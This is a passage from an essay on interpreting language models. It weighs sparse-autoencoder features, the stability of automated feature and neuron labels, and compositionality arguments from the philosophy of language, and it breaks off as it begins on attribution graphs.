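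They tested the third theorem on the first letters of words, on cities within regions, and on biological species. Features at every level of these hierarchies were easiest to find in the two largest dictionary sizes. A general feature for the letter "a" disappears and then comes back. The table gives the share of test items, grouped by their first two letters, on which the best feature for "a" was active.

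| Features in the dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active features, rather than from dictionary size.

The theory also offers a different explanation for the holist's best evidence, that related features lie close together. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues think that these features are mixtures that share a San Francisco component, and that a lower penalty would separate them. In their dictionaries, the median cosine between features for different two-letter beginnings fell from 0.144 to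 0.008 as dictionary size rose from about 32,000 to 131,000. If that holds generally, a better dictionary would give the holist fewer neighbours from which to read a feature's meaning.

Researchers don't yet know whether any of this is true of the features they label in Gemma or Claude. Those features describe activations at a single token inside a model that generates text, and Peng and colleagues leave studying such activations as the next step.

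Their results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. A dictionary of 4,096 features contains mostly common ones, which recur in both sets of experiments, while a dictionary of 131,000 contains many rare ones. Even 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000 features, many more than the small dictionary has in total. The disagreement is about whether the rare features would eventually recur consistently too.

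### What instability shows about the model

In the seed experiments, a new seed changes the dictionary used to describe GPT-2's activations but not GPT-2 itself, so an unstable dictionary doesn't show that the model's own representations are unstable. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the autoencoder's training, which can reach many different solutions.

Dictionaries can disagree even where the underlying features are definite. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the researchers had put 20 definite features there. The same disagreement would arise if a model used the plane as a whole, as it might for features that form a curve or a circle, so instability alone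 can't show which of the two is the case.

Stability is also imperfect evidence that a feature is real. Autoencoders with the older kind of penalty produce very consistent features, and in the GPT-2 experiments about 80% of their features recurred in nearly every run. But Chanin and colleagues found absorption in autoencoders of this kind too. Two runs could both produce a feature for words beginning with S except "short", because leaving out "short" lowers the penalty in both.

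Still, stability depends on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic labels could still get high scores. A plausible label can therefore score well even when the model contains nothing for it to describe, and checking whether the feature recurs helps to rule this out.

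Hodges's theorem about words avoids most of these difficulties because it starts from a known list of expressions. An autoencoder has to find the parts and their contributions at the same time, so the kind of choice that "María no fuma" presented remains open. Peng and colleagues' first theorem would settle the choice if its postulate and richness condition held for language models. The November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether there are true features for autoencoders to recover. It recommends that researchers report how often features recur across seeds, in addition to how well a dictionary rebuilds activations.

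## Whether labels fail in the way the context principle predicts

If automatic labels can score well on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, a good score is only weak evidence that a label is right. Researchers have also put labels through stricter tests and found many mistakes. These mistakes alone don't support the context principle, because nearly any theory of meaning allows for bad labels. They would support it only if the principle predicted which labels go wrong, and where.

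### What the principle would predict

The context principle yields a testable prediction about labels if a feature's meaning is treated as its contribution, since a contribution can vary with the other features active at the same time (the feature's companions). Nobody seems to have drawn a prediction about labels from Frege this way, but it follows in a few steps. Other readings predict nothing useful. On the literal reading, every isolated label is false, which can't explain why some labels do much better than others. The methodological reading requires only that whoever writes a label look at the feature in context, and labelling models already work from whole passages.

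Suppose a label gives a feature's average contribution across the examples that the labelling model saw. Let $g(s)$ be the contribution when the companions are $s$. Let $p(s)$ be the share of those examples with companions $s$, and $q(s)$ the share in the texts where somebody later relies on the label. The true average in the later texts then differs from the label by

$$\sum_s\,[q(s)-p(s)]\,g(s).$$

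In the invented example of "good" and "not", the share of negated cases rose from 10% in the original texts to 50% in the complaints, so the difference is $(0.5-0.9)\times 2+(0.5-0.1)\times(-1.5)=-1.4$. If $g$ were the same for all companions, the difference would be zero, however much the companions changed. The formula also covers labels about what activates a feature, where $g(s)$ could be the share of mentions of salt that activate feature 560.

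If the context principle explains the labelling errors, they should increase as the features active alongside the labelled one become less like those in the labelling examples, and information about these accompanying features should reduce the errors. A holist should instead expect labels to fail mainly at the border between a feature and its nearest neighbours, just as "sheep" is a bad translation of "mouton" only where the French word refers to the meat, which English calls "mutton".

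### A neuron whose label changed with the text

An early experiment on BERT seems at first to show the predicted pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about what a song means. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

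A label based on any one source would have seemed clear, but the other two would have shown it to be wrong. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

But the researchers also tested random directions, which there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of sentences drawn at random. A random direction is nothing like a word whose meaning varies with the sentence, so the context principle can't explain this result.

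Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the change in labels to how sentences are arranged in the activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood and share a subject. Annotators' readiness to see patterns probably added to the effect. The labels changed because the annotators had different sentences to choose from, and a label based on only the strongest few examples was unlikely to hold for the rest.

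### Labels for every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automatic labelling procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), they ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

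One likely reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers searched for better directions by repeatedly labelling a direction and adjusting it to fit its label. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for these directions. The labels were as isolated as before, so much of the problem seems to have come from choosing neurons as the unit to label. The comparison favours the new directions, though, because the search tuned each one to raise its own score.

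OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation, and could be inaccurate on unfamiliar text. The label also doesn't describe what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that it covered and put them into sentences. On average the neurons were active on only 64% of these. The labels covered only 50% of the test cases on which the neurons were active. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration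 of Independence. Among these 300 labels, the original scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.1) with accuracy on the new test.

How could such labels have scored so well? Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five at random. If "2001" occurs in one passage in 1,000, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is

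$$1-0.999^5\approx 0.005 .$$

The label would nearly always get a perfect score, though it is wrong about half of what it covers. Choosing better test passages exposes this error and requires no knowledge of the other neurons' activity.

Huang and colleagues then tested how the neurons affect the model's answers. They gave the model a text such as "The year after 2023 is", but set certain neurons to the values they had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels worked no better than neurons chosen at random, though the labels helped a little with numbers. Neurons chosen because they were active on the right words did far better, but it took hundreds of them, and the researchers never found a neuron that could change the answer alone.

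This is a reason to look at larger units, but not quite Frege's reason. Those neurons together represented one concept, as letters together spell a word, whereas Frege was concerned with the words in a sentence, each of which contributes something of its own.

Some of the labels were also hard to interpret. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks, and over 30% of the labels in the full set contained the phrase "related to". Grindrod's "references to salt in various contexts" is nearly as vague. But vague wording can't explain most of the errors in this test, because the researchers had removed ambiguous sentences from it.

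### What activates a feature and what it does

Features from sparse autoencoders should be easier to label than neurons. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both, and compared two kinds of label. An input-based label is the usual kind, which a language model writes after seeing passages that activate the feature. For an output-based label, it sees the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. One way to find these is to compute

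$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d),$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction, norm is the rescaling that the model applies at its final layer, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every possible next token. Another way is to turn the feature up on some random passages and record which scores change most.

One test checked whether a label described the inputs that activate its feature. A language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. A second test checked whether the label described the feature's effect on outputs. A judge saw three sets of texts, one from steering with this feature and two from steering with others, and had to pick the set that matched the label, which random guessing would get right a third of the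 time.

Input-based labels did better on the first test and output-based labels did better on the second. The smallest gaps were a few percentage points and the largest were between 15 and 30. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For one feature, the activating sentences were about business and competition, but the feature made war-related words more likely. A label based on either fact alone would not be false, but the two together suggest that the feature contributes "war" to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

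Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels for 100 features where both labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and described different but complementary aspects of another 23. The output-based label was more general for 23, and the labels had no clear connection for the remaining 13. So even good labels often leave something out. But the researchers added information about the feature itself, not about which other features were active with it. The improvement therefore supports labelling features by their contributions, but it doesn't show that those contributions depend on which other features are active.

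The choice of passages can also hide a feature completely. In some dictionaries for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features counted as "dead" because no passage in the collection activated them. Prompts built from the output-based evidence activated 62% of a sample of dead features from the model's main activations, but only 9% of those from one kind of intermediate layer.

### Reading directions and writing directions

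Liu and Deng don't use passages to identify what a feature is about. They compare each feature's weights directly with the weights the model uses for tokens. A feature's encoder row $e_i$ is its reading direction, and its decoder column $d_i$ is its writing direction. For a token $t$ with input vector $u_t$ and output vector $v_t$, the two scores are

$$\text{reading: } \langle e_i, u_t\rangle, \qquad \text{writing: } \langle \mathrm{norm}(d_i), v_t\rangle .$$

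The first estimates how much the token tends to activate the feature, and the second estimates how much more likely the feature makes that token to come next. For feature 2250 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest writing scores include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

They then counted the features tied to a coherent group of tokens. To qualify, a feature had to have top ten tokens with similar spellings and similar vectors, and scores concentrated on a few tokens. An average of 24.01% of features per layer qualified by writing direction in Gemma-2-2B, and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B.

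These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. About 50% of features would have qualified at the 25th percentile, and about 10% at the stricter 75th. The percentages also don't measure how many features have accurate labels, because a feature for sarcasm might not favour any small group of similar tokens, yet "sarcasm" could still describe it accurately.

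The pattern across layers is more robust. In Gemma-2, token-coherent features are common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end, across a wide range of thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that are token-coherent by reading direction starts high and almost disappears after the first third of the model. The share by writing direction starts near zero and passes 50% in the last layer. Early features in that model seem to specialise in recognising tokens and late ones in predicting them, so an input-based label should suit the early ones better.

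To check that the writing scores predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 token-coherent features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each with a feature that failed all three criteria but was active at the same place and had a direction of similar length. Ablating the coherent feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the paired feature. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

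That comparison is somewhat lopsided, since nobody expected the partner to affect that particular token. But the researchers also used a standard measure of the difference between distributions to see how much each ablation changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The medians ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 for coherent features and were at most 0.005 for the others.

Each ablation used only the passage that activated the coherent feature most. The results therefore show that one can often infer a feature's effect from its weights, at least where the feature is most active. They don't show whether the effect would be the same when different features are active alongside it.

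### Features that steer attention

Liu and Deng provide better evidence for the context principle in a second experiment, on how features affect attention in the next layer. If feature $i$ is active on the current token, it adds a vector $q_i$ to that token's query, and if feature $j$ is active on an earlier token, it adds a vector $k_j$ to that token's key. Leaving out rescaling and some terms from constant offsets, the attention score between the two tokens is

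$$\sum_i\sum_j z_i z_j\,\frac{\langle q_i,k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the strengths of the features and $n$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Every term is a product of two strengths. If feature $j$ is absent, feature $i$ has nothing to match it with, and that term is zero. This is the same arithmetic as "not good", where "not" has no effect unless there is something to negate.

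Some features specialise in guiding attention, which runs in several parallel units called heads. A query specialist is a feature that, in at least one head, would give over 95% of its attention to ten other features. A key hub is a feature that gets, on average, over 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Ablating a query specialist changed the attention it was meant to affect by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a matched feature did. For key hubs, the median was 9 to 37 times as much.

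In most layers of Gemma, features without a coherent group of tokens tended to take a larger part in attention, though the two kinds of feature overlapped considerably. In the early layers of Llama, the reverse was often true.

An attention feature need not match any recognisable token, so a label based on activating passages could easily miss its role. A good description would be something like "makes this token attend to a person's name". This refers to what other features represent elsewhere in the text, so it is not an isolated label. The context principle therefore predicts a failure here, although the other relevant features are on other tokens and not in the same activation.

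*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives further evidence that some features perform a function rather than represent a subject. It found small groups of features that recurred across four tasks in which a model has to infer a pattern from its prompt, even though the tasks differed in vocabulary and format. None of these features was among those selected for facts about cities and countries. The researchers add that this doesn't mean a whole dictionary divides neatly into the two kinds.

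### Newer tests of labels

Many labelling errors in recent tests are simpler than those the context principle predicts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was about instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A better labelling model corrected both mistakes while still describing one feature at a time.

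The choice of examples also makes a large difference. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) labelled 512 features twice, once from ordinary passages and once from texts generated to activate the features strongly. Given the labels from ordinary passages, a judge recognised 71% of new passages that activated the feature. Given those from generated texts, it recognised only 38%, although it was better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature. The features and the form of the labels were the same in both cases. Part of the gap may be due to the 11% of features that the generated texts failed to activate.

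Label scores can also mislead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the labelling pipeline, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports shortcuts in the data used for scoring. *Activation Oracles* tested 20,000 labels for each layer to find good ones for training data, and kept about 15,000.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports the newer result closest to the prediction, and like Smolensky's example it concerns coffee. The paper compared three features with similar labels. The one for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active mainly after phrases like "cup of" or after "drank". A second, for topics related to coffee, also depended on context, but in a way its label would lead one to expect. The third, for "mentions of coffee and related terms", hardly depended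 on context, and the labels don't indicate these differences.

The first feature fits the context principle, because its label would fail wherever somebody mentions coffee without drinking it. But adding "after 'cup of' or 'drank'" could repair the label, and that phrase refers to words in the text, not to other features. The third feature counts against the view that every feature depends on its context, though the study looked only at short passages.

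### Labels for whole passages

If single tokens are too small a unit, one could train the autoencoder on longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs that average, and another uses it to predict the average for a neighbouring passage. They compared these with two token-level autoencoders for the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. All the autoencoders had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens.

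A judge looked at ten passages for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. It counted a feature as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In the version that rebuilds averages, 34.8% of features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level autoencoder.

It was also much better at recognising backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. The word "wait" often signals this, but "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any change of plan. After the researchers removed such cue words, the passage-level feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the examples, while the token-level features detected under 5%. With the cue words left in, a token-level autoencoder detected reasoning best.

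A judge tested each label by deciding whether it fitted four passages that activated the feature and four that did not. The label's score is the harmonic mean of the share of activating passages the judge accepted and the share of the others it rejected, so a label that fits every passage scores zero. Wang and colleagues report more readable labels for the version that predicts neighbouring passages than for the token-level autoencoders.

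A larger unit does seem to help, then, but because the features themselves changed, which is not the reason a follower of Frege would give. Each passage-level feature was still labelled in isolation, and the labelling model was not told which other features occurred with it. Counting high-level features also penalises narrow ones, even though "the word 'Hates' in film titles" is an excellent label for a narrow feature. An average over hundreds of tokens is also not much like a sentence, since shuffling the activations would leave it unchanged.

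### Rival explanations of the errors

| Explanation | Where labels should fail | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| The feature depends on its companions | Texts with unfamiliar companions | Describing the companions |
| The feature depends on its neighbours | Texts that suit a similar feature | Comparing it with similar features |
| It has several unrelated meanings | Texts that involve a meaning the label omits | A list of meanings, or a better unit |
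| The examples were unrepresentative | Weak activations and other kinds of text | A wider choice of examples |
| The wording is vague | Borderline cases | Clearer wording |
| The dictionary is faulty | Arbitrary exceptions, and texts unlike its training data | A better dictionary |

Several of these explanations predict that labels will do worse on unfamiliar texts, so that result alone can't distinguish between them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary should satisfy. It also reports what happened when an autoencoder trained on web pages was applied to other kinds of text. More pairs of features broke the conditions the further the new text was in meaning from the old. A label could therefore fail on unfamiliar text because the dictionary fits that text badly. The feature's companions would usually have changed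 too, so it is easy to confuse the effect of a bad fit with the effect of different companions.

Some dictionary faults produce features that no labeller could label well. *DECODE* (2026) tries to separate these faults from labelling mistakes, and gives the example of two features that are active on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. No short phrase could specify which terms activate each feature. Absorption is a milder fault, since "words beginning with S, except 'short'" is at least a possible label.

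Features with several meanings need a different remedy. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations of a feature and test each one on new text, which should find meanings that a single pass would miss. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out features with mixed meanings, as well as labels as vague as "things" or "important words". This gives cleaner labels, but partly because it leaves out the difficult features.

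The evidence about what reduces errors mostly favours the rival explanations. Better units, better examples and better labelling models have all improved labels without describing a feature's companions. The context principle has stronger support from features that steer attention, whose effects depend on what is active on other tokens, and from occasional surprises in steering experiments. For example, three Qwen features ruined a recipe for tomato soup only when researchers suppressed them together. Both kinds of evidence concern what features do, whereas most labels describe what activates them.

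The holist's explanation has had less attention, but researchers can test it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels on ordinary texts and on harder ones, where a feature with a similar direction is active but the labelled feature is not. If labels failed mainly on the harder texts, and comparing the two features corrected the labels, that would support the holist.

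### An experiment that would separate them

Nobody seems to have tested the prediction about companions directly. Researchers could start with features that recur across random seeds and appear to have a single meaning, and label them from examples at every level of activity. This would remove most of the rival causes in advance. They could then sort new texts by whether the feature's companions resemble those in the labelling examples, while keeping the feature's own strength and the general kind of text the same.

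*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests labels across languages, scripts and rewordings, and shows how to change one factor at a time. Serbian is a useful case because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Changing a sentence's script while keeping its meaning fixed would show whether a label fails because of surface form, which should be checked before attributing the failure to the companions.

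Some labelling models would then also be given the companions' labels, and others an equally long list of labels for unrelated features. The second group is needed because any extra text might change how carefully a model writes. If only the companions' labels helped, and they helped most on texts with unfamiliar companions, the errors would be those the context principle predicts.

For labels about effects, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) has a suitable method. It selects the most active features for a prompt, keeps or removes different subsets of them, and measures how the model's behaviour changes while the rest of the activation stays fixed. With two features and an output measure $m$, the interaction between them is

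$$m(\text{both})-m(\text{first only})-m(\text{second only})+m(\text{neither}).$$

For "not good" this is $-1.5-0-2+0=-3.5$, and it would be zero if neither word changed the other's effect. The study also repeats its measurements with random directions that span the same space, the kind of control that exposed the illusion in BERT.

A dictionary can even include such interactions. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples of features,

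$$\hat h = b+\sum_i z_i d_i+\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j d_{ij}+\sum_{i<j<k} z_i z_j z_k d_{ijk},$$

so that what a feature adds to the reconstruction depends on which others are active. For a GPT-2 dictionary of 16,384 features, this takes only about 3% more parameters. One could label the same features with and without a description of their largest pair terms, and check which labels better predict the effects of ablation in new company.

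## When a description built from labelled parts is adequate

Adding terms for pairs and triples of features lets a dictionary describe more of what happens in a model. But with enough extra terms, a dictionary can fit any set of measurements, even if its labels are wrong. Several logicians and linguists found the same difficulty with compositionality when they proved that one can make almost any assignment of meanings compositional.

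### How to make any language compositional

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives the usual formal definition. A meaning function $m$ is compositional if, for every grammatical rule $F$, there is an operation $G$ on meanings such that

$$m(F(a_1,\dots,a_k)) = G(m(a_1),\dots,m(a_k)).$$

If $F$ joins "brown" to "cow", then $G$ must produce the meaning of "brown cow" from the meanings of the two words. The definition puts no other limit on $G$. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates this with an absurd translation of French, in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. This list is itself a function from the words to these meanings. A language violates the definition only if replacing a word with its synonym can change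 the meaning of the whole expression, so a language without synonyms satisfies it automatically.

Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that any meanings at all can pass this test if one may replace the grammar. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, left the grammar alone and replaced the meanings of the words. His new meaning function $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu(s\cdot t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)), \qquad \mu(s)(s) = m(s).$$

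The first equation makes the meaning of $s$ a function that maps the meaning of $t$ to the meaning of $s$ followed by $t$. The second ensures that one can still recover the old meaning. One of his examples is the idiom "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. In a tiny language containing "high", "wall" and "seas", the new meaning of "high" is a list of cases. Before "wall" it gives a high wall, and before "seas" it gives the open sea. This list makes the idiom compositional without explaining anything about "high".

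Westerståhl thinks such theorems are beside the point, because linguists begin with a grammar and with meanings that they have reasons to accept. He adds that there is a much easier trick, which is to count each expression as part of its own meaning:

$$m'(a) = (a,\, m(a)).$$

No two expressions now mean the same, so nothing can break the definition.

One could similarly define the meaning of an activation as the list of its active labels. The labels would then automatically determine the meaning of the whole, even if somebody swapped "salt" and "roofs" throughout the dictionary. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument about sentences from Paul Horwich.) So making a description of a model compositional is trivial unless something other than convenience determines what the parts are and how they combine.

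### Short rules and long lists

Zadrozny's remedy was to restrict the operations one may use. For example, if we build the numeral 347 by adding digits on the right, the value of "34" followed by "7" is $10\times 34+7$, and the same rule works for every numeral. If we add digits on the left, "3" is worth 300 before "47" but 30 before "7". Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the values of the new digit and the existing numeral gives the right answer every time.

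His grammar also allows numerals to begin with zero, which makes things worse. "7" and "07" both mean seven, but a 3 in front turns them into 37 and 307, so no operation on the values alone could work. The repair is to record the length $\ell$ of a numeral along with its value $v$. Putting the digit $d$ in front then gives

$$(v,\ell)\ \longmapsto\ (10^{\ell}d+v,\ \ell+1).$$

Like Westerståhl's trick, this gives "7" and "07" different meanings. But it adds only one number to each meaning, and the rule works for numerals that nobody has written before.

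In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny later proposed to call a semantics compositional only if it is the simplest one that satisfies the definition of compositionality, where simplest means shortest to describe. In his example, ten verbs and a hundred nouns form 1,000 phrases, all regular except "kick bucket", which means to die. Listing every phrase with its meaning takes 18,000 symbols, and making the meanings compositional with lookup tables takes about 30,000. A grammar with a class of ordinary verbs, a class of ordinary nouns and a separate line for the idiom takes fewer than 300.

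The same counting applies to features. Suppose 40 features are active on a token, and we want to predict the model's output when any combination of them is removed. A table of every combination would need $2^{40}$ entries, about 1.1 trillion. If the features' effects simply add up, 40 numbers plus a starting value are enough. If each pair can also interact, we need another $40\times 39/2=780$. A description with 820 numbers would be tedious to read, but if it predicted the rest of the table, it would be a discovery about the model.

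A short description can still be wrong, though. If we build numerals from the left but keep the rule for building them from the right, we get a short and fully compositional account on which "37" means seventy-three. We can find the mistake only by checking the account against what numerals mean.

### Conditions on a good description

None of these writers was discussing features in language models, but their arguments suggest four conditions that a description should meet:

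1. **Its parts are stable.** If each new autoencoder gives different features, researchers are nearly as free to choose the parts as Janssen was to choose the grammar.
2. **Each part contributes much the same thing everywhere, or its contribution changes by a short rule.** This excludes labels that are really lists of cases.
3. **It states how the parts combine.** A bare list of active labels fails here.
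4. **It correctly predicts what happens in new combinations.** Any description can fit the cases used to write it.

To apply the last condition, we have to decide which combinations are fair tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" must also understand "within a watch", and perhaps they need not. A description of a model should likewise be tested on combinations that real texts produce, since a failure on an impossible activation may tell us little. The model's own ability to handle new sentences is also not enough, because the encyclopedia treats it as an open question whether language models do this by combining meanings.

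The conditions don't require strict compositionality. In chess notation, "Nb5" means that a knight moves to the square b5, but it doesn't specify where the knight came from. According to the encyclopedia, anyone who has followed the game knows the knight's previous square, so players can read notation for games they have never seen. Lappin and Zadrozny argue more generally, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, that a theory of meaning can be systematic without being compositional. A good description of a feature may therefore refer to something earlier in the text, as long as it tells the reader what to look for.

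Under the simplest composition rule, only the set of active features matters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that this rule worked for artificial inputs to a toy model. When the researchers changed the meaning of natural passages in controlled ways, the set of active features didn't change as human concepts would. They take this as a sign that the rule fails on real language. This evidence is suggestive, but a model might group things differently from people and still follow a simple rule of its own.

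*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) has a more promising rule, based on an idea of Smolensky's. Each word in a sentence fills a role, such as subject or object. Write $f$ for the vector of a word and $r$ for the vector of a role. "Dog bites man" is then

$$T = f_{\text{dog}}\,r_{\text{subj}}^{\top} + f_{\text{bites}}\,r_{\text{verb}}^{\top} + f_{\text{man}}\,r_{\text{obj}}^{\top}.$$

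If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $T$ by $r_{\text{subj}}$ leaves only $f_{\text{dog}}$. Doing the same for "man bites dog" gives $f_{\text{man}}$, so the rule distinguishes the two sentences, which a plain sum of word features could not do.

The paper derives the features of sparse autoencoders from representations of this kind. It tests whether autoencoders trained on whole-sentence representations learn features that match known pairs of word and position, such as "actor" as subject. A TopK autoencoder's features matched the pairs less well than those of an autoencoder trained with the pairs as a guide. The researchers expected this, since an ordinary autoencoder is trained without information about which features to find. But a model could therefore follow a neat rule even if an ordinary autoencoder's features did not quite match the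 parts that the rule combines.

### Labels written as formulas

Researchers who study image classifiers have been writing labels with a composition rule for several years. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They used a network trained to recognise scenes and a collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts and colours. If $N$ is the set of pixels where a neuron is most active and $L$ is the set that fits the formula, the score is

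$$\frac{|N\cap L|}{|N\cup L|}.$$

A neuron active on 10 pixels, with a formula that fits 20 and an overlap of 5, would score $5/25=0.2$.

An earlier method had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", which scored 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17. The formula includes pitches, courts and stadiums but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general. Across all the neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts and that the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

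A formula can also miss a simpler description. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random list. The pictures had vertical rails in common, but nobody had marked rails in the collection. "Vertical rails" is shorter than the formula and would also apply to pictures of things the formula doesn't mention.

A higher score is limited evidence for a description, because longer formulas score better anyway. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) notes that the best possible score approaches 1 if there is no limit on length, which is the same problem as Zadrozny's list of cases. Caution is also needed because the method produces formulas even for untrained networks, typically ones like "Black OR Blue OR Grey", as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with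 Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

In a trained network, they sorted each neuron's activity into five bands and wrote a formula for each band. The lowest band got one of these default formulas for 93% of neurons, and the highest band never did. Across all five bands, they judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated things, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked at the strongest activity. Both figures depend on people's judgement of what is related. Still, a formula that fits a neuron's strongest activity may describe the rest of its behaviour poorly.

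The fourth condition matters most when two formulas fit the data equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin searched for the best possible formulas of up to three concepts, and found that between 9% and 39% of those from the usual search were not the best, depending on the network. In some cases the new formula had the same concepts and the same score but different brackets:

- (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
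- (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The two formulas agree on all the pictures in the collection, because none shows a ball pit in a dining room. For such a picture, the first formula predicts that the neuron will be inactive, and the second predicts that it will be active. La Rosa and Gilpin count the second as correct because the first suggests an exception that nobody has checked. But the second also makes a prediction about this untested case, and checking either prediction would require a picture of a ball pit in a dining room.

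Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas on new inputs. One network they studied takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. One of its neurons makes the answer "contradiction" more likely when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't. Mu and Andreas used formulas for neurons like this one to write sentences that changed the network's answers in predictable ways. In this network, the neurons with the best-fitting formulas tended to be active when the answers were wrong, presumably because such crude rules aren't enough for the task.

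These formulas combine concepts in a picture or a text. They don't describe how one part of the network affects another, so they only partly meet the third condition.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. Grindrod describes the method as presented in two 2025 papers, one by Ameisen and colleagues and the other by Lindsey and colleagues. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to one part of a layer and predicts that part's output. The version in these papers uses a single set of features for the whole model, and rebuilds each layer by adding up contributions from features in that layer and all earlier ones. This lets researchers trace an effect from one layer to another.

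Grindrod's example is the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The graph shows roughly these steps:

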